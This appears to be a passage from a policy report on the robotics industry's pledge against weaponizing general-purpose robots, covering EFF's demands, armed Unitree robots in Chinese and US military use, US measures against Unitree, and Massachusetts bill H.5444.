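American civil-liberties groups were asking for limits on police robots before the pledge existed. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) backed a New York City bill that would have barred police from using armed robots or threatening to use them. The bill also covered the use of any robot in a way likely to kill, which would have included the Dallas robot regardless of what its makers called it or how it moved.

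The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has campaigned against armed police robots since 2021. Adam Bry's June 2026 remarks about armed military drones alarmed it because Skydio also supplies drones to many American police forces. EFF concluded that whether police arm their drones depends more on companies' "internal ethical commitments" than on law, and Bry had just shown how easily a company can change its mind. EFF also worried about Campus Guardian Angel, a firm that planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools that autumn. The drones would crash into an attacker or spray irritants, and EFF feared they would injure bystanders and make armed drones seem normal.

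EFF wants a single law that forbids police to injure anyone with drones or robots, whether by deadly force or by "less-lethal" means such as tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets. It also wants cities and states to stop buying armed models. By this standard, San Francisco's 2022 policy, the first by an American city to bar police from killing with robots, is too weak because it covers only deadly force. The rule on injury matters more than the one on purchases because police can improvise an armed robot without buying one, as they did in Dallas.

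The pledge comes closer to these demands than its critics suggest. Brendan Schulman's definition of weaponization covers any harmful device on a robot, so it would include a taser. But EFF's rule would also forbid ramming someone with a drone, which needs no added device.

The ban on less-lethal force is the most disputable part. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against armed robots in 2024, partly because police sometimes use robots to apply such force when driving armed suspects out of a building (Police Magazine, 2024). If the alternative is to send in officers with guns, the robot may be safer for everyone, including the suspect. EFF's concern about bystanders is strongest in a crowded school and weaker when a suspect is barricaded alone.

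On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva talks ended, EFF's Guariglia (2026) argued in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that killer robots are not "just an international issue" and that Americans have no laws to protect them from armed police machines. San Francisco's policy is a partial exception, but it applies only in that city.

### The signatories' reply

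The signatories can fairly answer that fewer companies would have signed a broader pledge. Six companies from North America, Europe and Asia signed this one. Clearpath had kept its military clients, and Boston Dynamics sells to armies and police, so neither was likely to sign a promise to refuse military or police work. The narrow text also left each company free to go further on its own, as Clearpath and Boston Dynamics did.

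The companies also asked for legislation in the letter itself and never offered their pledge as a substitute for law. Connolly accepted part of this reply, since she considered such pledges "progressive steps" while states had no rules of their own.

The signatories and their critics still disagree about whom the law should bind. The signatories wrote mainly about private misuse, and a law against that could exempt soldiers and police. EFF wants rules for the police, and Stop Killer Robots wants rules for armies. The six companies take no issue with what states already use to defend themselves, so they are unlikely to campaign together for limits on armies.

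## What happened after the pledge: armed Unitree robots and the laws its signers sought

Since Unitree signed the letter in October 2022, a Chinese college and the armed forces of two countries have put weapons on its robots. Boston Dynamics has pursued the kind of law the letter asked for, and one chamber of the Massachusetts legislature passed such a bill in May 2026.

### Armed Unitree robots since 2023

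The earliest known case after the pledge involved US Marines. In November 2023, they fitted a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher and tested it, according to a 2025 investigation by Kharon, a firm that sells information on sanctions and other business risks.

Six months later the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, its annual exercise with Cambodia. One weighed about 15 kilograms and the other about 50, according to Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat*. The smaller one scouted the streets of a mock town by remote control and sent back data on obstacles. It can run for two to four hours and plan its own route. The larger one can also strike targets.

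AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon* reported that Unitree's name was clearly visible on the side of the armed robot and identified it as a Go2, which starts at $1,600. Kharon identified it as a B1, a larger Unitree model. Both models may have been there, but the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said the heavier robot had the combat role, which suggests the armed one was the B1. A soldier steered it with a handheld device, and neither AOL nor Kharon describes it deciding for itself when to fire.

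In April 2025 the PLA released a propaganda video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". In it, a robot with an automatic rifle on its back runs beside soldiers and hits a target, and a close-up shows the Go2 logo. YingYu Lin, who studies the PLA at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Kharon that the video marked "a moment of mutual understanding between both sides". But the logo only identifies the manufacturer and doesn't show that it agreed to appear.

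A vocational college in Chongqing, which the local government founded with Huawei, posted about its own drill on 2 July 2025. One Unitree robot dog carried a rifle, and another fired a rocket across an athletic field and set its target alight, to cheers from the crowd. State media reported that students, staff and a military training team developed the demonstration together.

In February 2026, two fake videos of Unitree's humanoid robots firing rifles spread online, and one post drew more than 1.5 million views. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, showed that both were made with AI. In one, a robot glides through a stack of sandbags and a rifle magazine vanishes. The person who uploaded them to the Chinese video site Bilibili had labelled them as AI-generated, but someone later added an imitation CCTV logo to one. The fakes don't cast doubt on the exercise in Cambodia, the PLA video or the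 Chongqing drill, which CCTV, the PLA and the college publicised themselves.

### Unitree's denial and its customers

When the footage from Cambodia appeared, Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military. In August 2025 it said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to War on the Rocks' *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about the drills, its sales to universities with military links, or any agreements with the PLA.

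Unitree's silence proves little because China tightened its rules on publishing information about the military in March 2025. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that Unitree could not reveal what it knew about the PLA's use of its robots "without breaking the law". Unitree's denial in August 2025 is also weaker evidence than its 2024 denial, because by then the company could hardly have admitted to such sales.

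How the PLA got the robots remains unclear. Kharon reviewed procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five were on American or Canadian export-control lists. One customer, the Harbin Institute of Technology, has been on the American list since 2020 for seeking US technology for Chinese missile programmes.

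In documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the letter, North University of China said its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". The university has long done weapons research for the PLA.

Universities also buy these robots for civilian purposes. Nearly 30 Chinese institutions bought Unitree products over five years, according to the Chinese news outlet WallStreetCN. Tongji University in Shanghai spent $1.15 million on them in March 2025 and said they were for research and student training, though it too has bid for PLA contracts.

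### American measures against Unitree

Kharon's business is finding risks of this kind, so its findings need independent support. Official American sources support its general account more than the details. In *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cheung (2025) named Unitree among China's leading robot companies and said that the PLA was developing "robotic infantry". But Kharon also quotes Cheung as an expert, so he is not an independent check.

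In June 2026 the Pentagon designated Unitree a "Chinese military company". The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) bases the designation on the Chinese state's indirect ownership of Unitree and on government assistance to the company as a "Little Giant", a title China gives to promising specialist firms. The notice describes the "Little Giant" assistance to the Chinese drone maker Autel Robotics in almost the same words. The entry on Unitree does not mention armed robots, sales to the PLA or universities, so the evidence about universities still depends on Kharon's reading of the procurement records.

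John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, had urged the government a year earlier to blacklist Unitree, partly because he feared that its robots in American prisons could be used for spying. He said in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) that the listed companies "are working with the Chinese military against our national interests". That claim goes well beyond the Pentagon's stated grounds for listing Unitree.

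According to *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree* (Ticong, 2026), the listing bars Unitree from direct Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, from selling to the Pentagon through outside suppliers. Unitree may still sell to other American customers.

A second measure may cost Unitree more. In late July the Federal Communications Commission, which must authorise wireless equipment before it is sold in the United States, acted against new foreign-made robots. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) described the measure as an import ban. According to Ma's *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Unitree then warned investors that its future models might not reach the American market, although its main existing products remained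 authorised.

The Pentagon based its measure on Unitree's ties to the Chinese state, and the communications rule depends on where a company builds its robots, so neither enforces the pledge. A foreign company that had kept the pledge could face the same barrier.

### Which promise Unitree may have broken

No public evidence shows that Unitree's own staff mounted a gun on a robot or wrote software to fire one, either of which would have broken the letter's central promise. Unitree blames third parties. The account of the Chongqing drill is consistent with that, since it mentions students, staff and a military team but not the company.

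Knowingly selling a robot to someone who planned to arm it would break the promise not to support others in weaponizing robots. The North University purchase comes closest to such a sale, but "weapon science and technology" may describe a field of research rather than a plan to attach a gun, and Kharon does not show that Unitree saw the university's statement. The purchase is therefore suspicious but doesn't establish a breach.

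Of the possible breaches, the evidence best supports a failure by Unitree to check its customers, though it doesn't prove one. The signatories promised to review intended uses "when possible", and Unitree could certainly have checked a university that the United States had publicly linked to missile programmes. The sales alone don't settle the matter, because a defence university can also use a robot dog to teach engineering, and some of the purchases may predate the letter. Unitree has not said publicly whether it reviewed these buyers or what it asked them.

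The PLA might also have bought the robots from a dealer, or received them from a university, without Unitree's knowledge, which would not break the company's pledge. The Marines' test shows how little an army needs the maker's help, since nobody has suggested that Unitree assisted them. War on the Rocks accepts that Unitree "isn't really lying" and argues that the Communist Party brought the military to the company through channels that required "no corporate consent". If this is right, the PLA could arm Unitree's robots even if the company kept its pledge.

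By July 2025, though, ignorance was a weaker excuse for Unitree, because its robots' role in Chinese military drills had been publicized for more than a year. The company had good reason to question its dealers and university customers more closely, and to work on the technical safeguards that the letter promised to explore.

Unitree also had reasons to stay quiet. Emergency state funding rescued the company in 2017, according to a government document that Kharon reviewed, and state-backed investors joined its funding round in June 2025. In February 2025, President Xi Jinping invited its founder, Wang Xingxing, and five other entrepreneurs to speak at a closed-door meeting. Unitree would risk a great deal by publicly objecting to how the PLA uses its robots, whereas Boston Dynamics can turn down a military customer with much less risk.

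### The other five signatories

No comparable evidence has emerged against Boston Dynamics, ANYbotics, Agility Robotics, Clearpath or Open Robotics. Boston Dynamics' founder, Marc Raibert, said in May 2024 that around 1,500 Spots were in use worldwide, so buyers have had many chances to misuse them. Price may explain the companies' record as well as the pledge does, since someone who wants to experiment with a gun on a robot dog is unlikely to choose Spot over a much cheaper Unitree.

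The trade publication The Robot Report gave the signatories an innovation award for the letter, but apparently no other companies joined them. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) listed the original six signatories, as did the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* a year later.

No signatory appears to have published a technical feature that detects a weapon on a robot or stops it from working. The Massachusetts bill offers waivers to companies that want to develop or test such technology, which suggests that legislators think much of this work remains to be done.

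### How the Massachusetts bill developed

Massachusetts legislators Lindsay Sabadosa and Michael Moore filed the first version of the bill in 2023 with help from Boston Dynamics, which is based in the state. The company presented the bill as a continuation of the pledge, and the ACLU of Massachusetts and robotics trade groups supported it. The bill would have fined violators $5,000 to $25,000.

In July 2024 the Massachusetts Senate added robotics rules to an economic development bill, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences*. A separate House bill left the Judiciary Committee that month but went no further before the session ended (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, 2024). The sponsors tried again the next session. At a July 2025 hearing, Kelly Peterson, a lawyer at Boston Dynamics, told legislators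 that people were already mounting machine guns on robot dogs and selling robots with flamethrowers.

The House passed the current version, H.5444, by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The only opponent, Republican John Gaskey, did not speak on the bill, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the floor, cited a Tennessee man whom authorities caught preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to detonate an explosive on a drone at a pride parade. Authorities stopped both plots without a law like H.5444, though the cases show that the danger is real. The bill would help prosecutors most when someone arms a robot but they cannot prove a plan to attack anyone.

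### What the bill would ban

The bill, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), avoids the terms that the letter left undefined. It defines a "robotic device" as anything that can move, navigate or fly at a distance from its operator, whether it follows commands or responds to sensor data. This covers drones and wheeled bomb-disposal robots as well as robot dogs. A "weapon" is any device "designed" to threaten, kill, disable or injure someone, and the bill's examples include firearms, explosives and chemical irritants.

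The bill would ban knowingly making, modifying, selling, possessing or operating a robot with a weapon on it. Prison terms would replace the 2023 fines. A first offender would serve at least 18 months and could receive up to five years, and a fourth offence would carry 10 to 15 years. The 18-month minimum would apply even to a hobbyist who puts pepper spray on a drone and never uses it.

The bill also forbids anyone, including officials, from using a robot to threaten a crime or to criminally harass or physically restrain a person, even if the robot is unarmed. Victims could sue for damages.

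The bill exempts the US Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard. It also exempts defence companies, but only for robots covered by a Pentagon contract or a waiver from the state attorney general. Ghost Robotics could build an armed Vision 60 in Massachusetts for the US Army under a Pentagon contract, but it would need a waiver to build one for a foreign army if no such contract covered it. Like the letter, the bill leaves a country's own armed forces alone.

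The bill leaves out the letter's promise to review customers. A company that sold an unarmed robot dog would not have to ask what the buyer wanted it for, so the bill would not affect sales like Unitree's to defence universities.

Police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger, and could train for these uses. Athol Daily News summarised the property exception as covering "imminent threats", but the text mentions only the destruction of property. The exception would let police blow open a door to reach a hostage, but not use a robot to kill a suspect, as Dallas police did in 2016.

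The bill's limits on searches are weaker than its supporters suggest. The 2023 version required a warrant before a robot entered private property, except in emergencies. Day told the House that police would need a warrant to send in a robot wherever an officer would need one. But H.5444 applies that rule, and the requirement that police file public reports, only to robots carrying a weapon or "disrupter technology", which bomb squads use to disable explosives. If police searched a house with an unarmed Spot, only existing search law would apply.

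### Objections from California and from sellers

Both chambers of the California legislature passed AB 2681 unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Mintz, Newsom thought it placed too many restrictions on police uses of robots that could be beneficial.

The Massachusetts bill is open to the same objection. It counts chemical irritants as weapons, so police could not send in a robot with tear gas to drive out an armed suspect. Legislators could answer the objection by exempting less-lethal force, but that would remove one of the main reasons the bill appeals to EFF, which wants such force banned too.

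Companies that sell armed robots have more to lose. Throwflame, an American company, sells a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back. The bill does not name flamethrowers, so the company could argue that its product was "designed" to burn brush or melt snow, not to hurt anyone. A court might find this more persuasive for a flamethrower than for a rifle. Lowering the Bar, a legal humour blog, mocked the 2023 bills for the opposite fault, a definition of "weapon" that covered nearly everything. The attorney general could settle some disputes by granting waivers for education or entertainment, which an art show like MSCHF's might also need.

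### Where the bill stands

H.5444 reached the Senate Ways and Means Committee on 21 May 2026, and on 2 September LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed this as the last action. The Senate's regular formal sessions had ended on 31 July. Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules allow later formal sessions for bills in conference committees, where negotiators reconcile the two chambers' versions. H.5444 had not reached that stage because the Senate had not passed its own version.

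Mintz thought the text could also be added to a larger package, such as an economic development bill. Legislators do not appear to have done this, since Guariglia wrote on 30 November that there were still no laws protecting Americans from armed police robots. If the Senate does not act before the session ends, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again, as they did after an earlier version lapsed on 31 December 2024.
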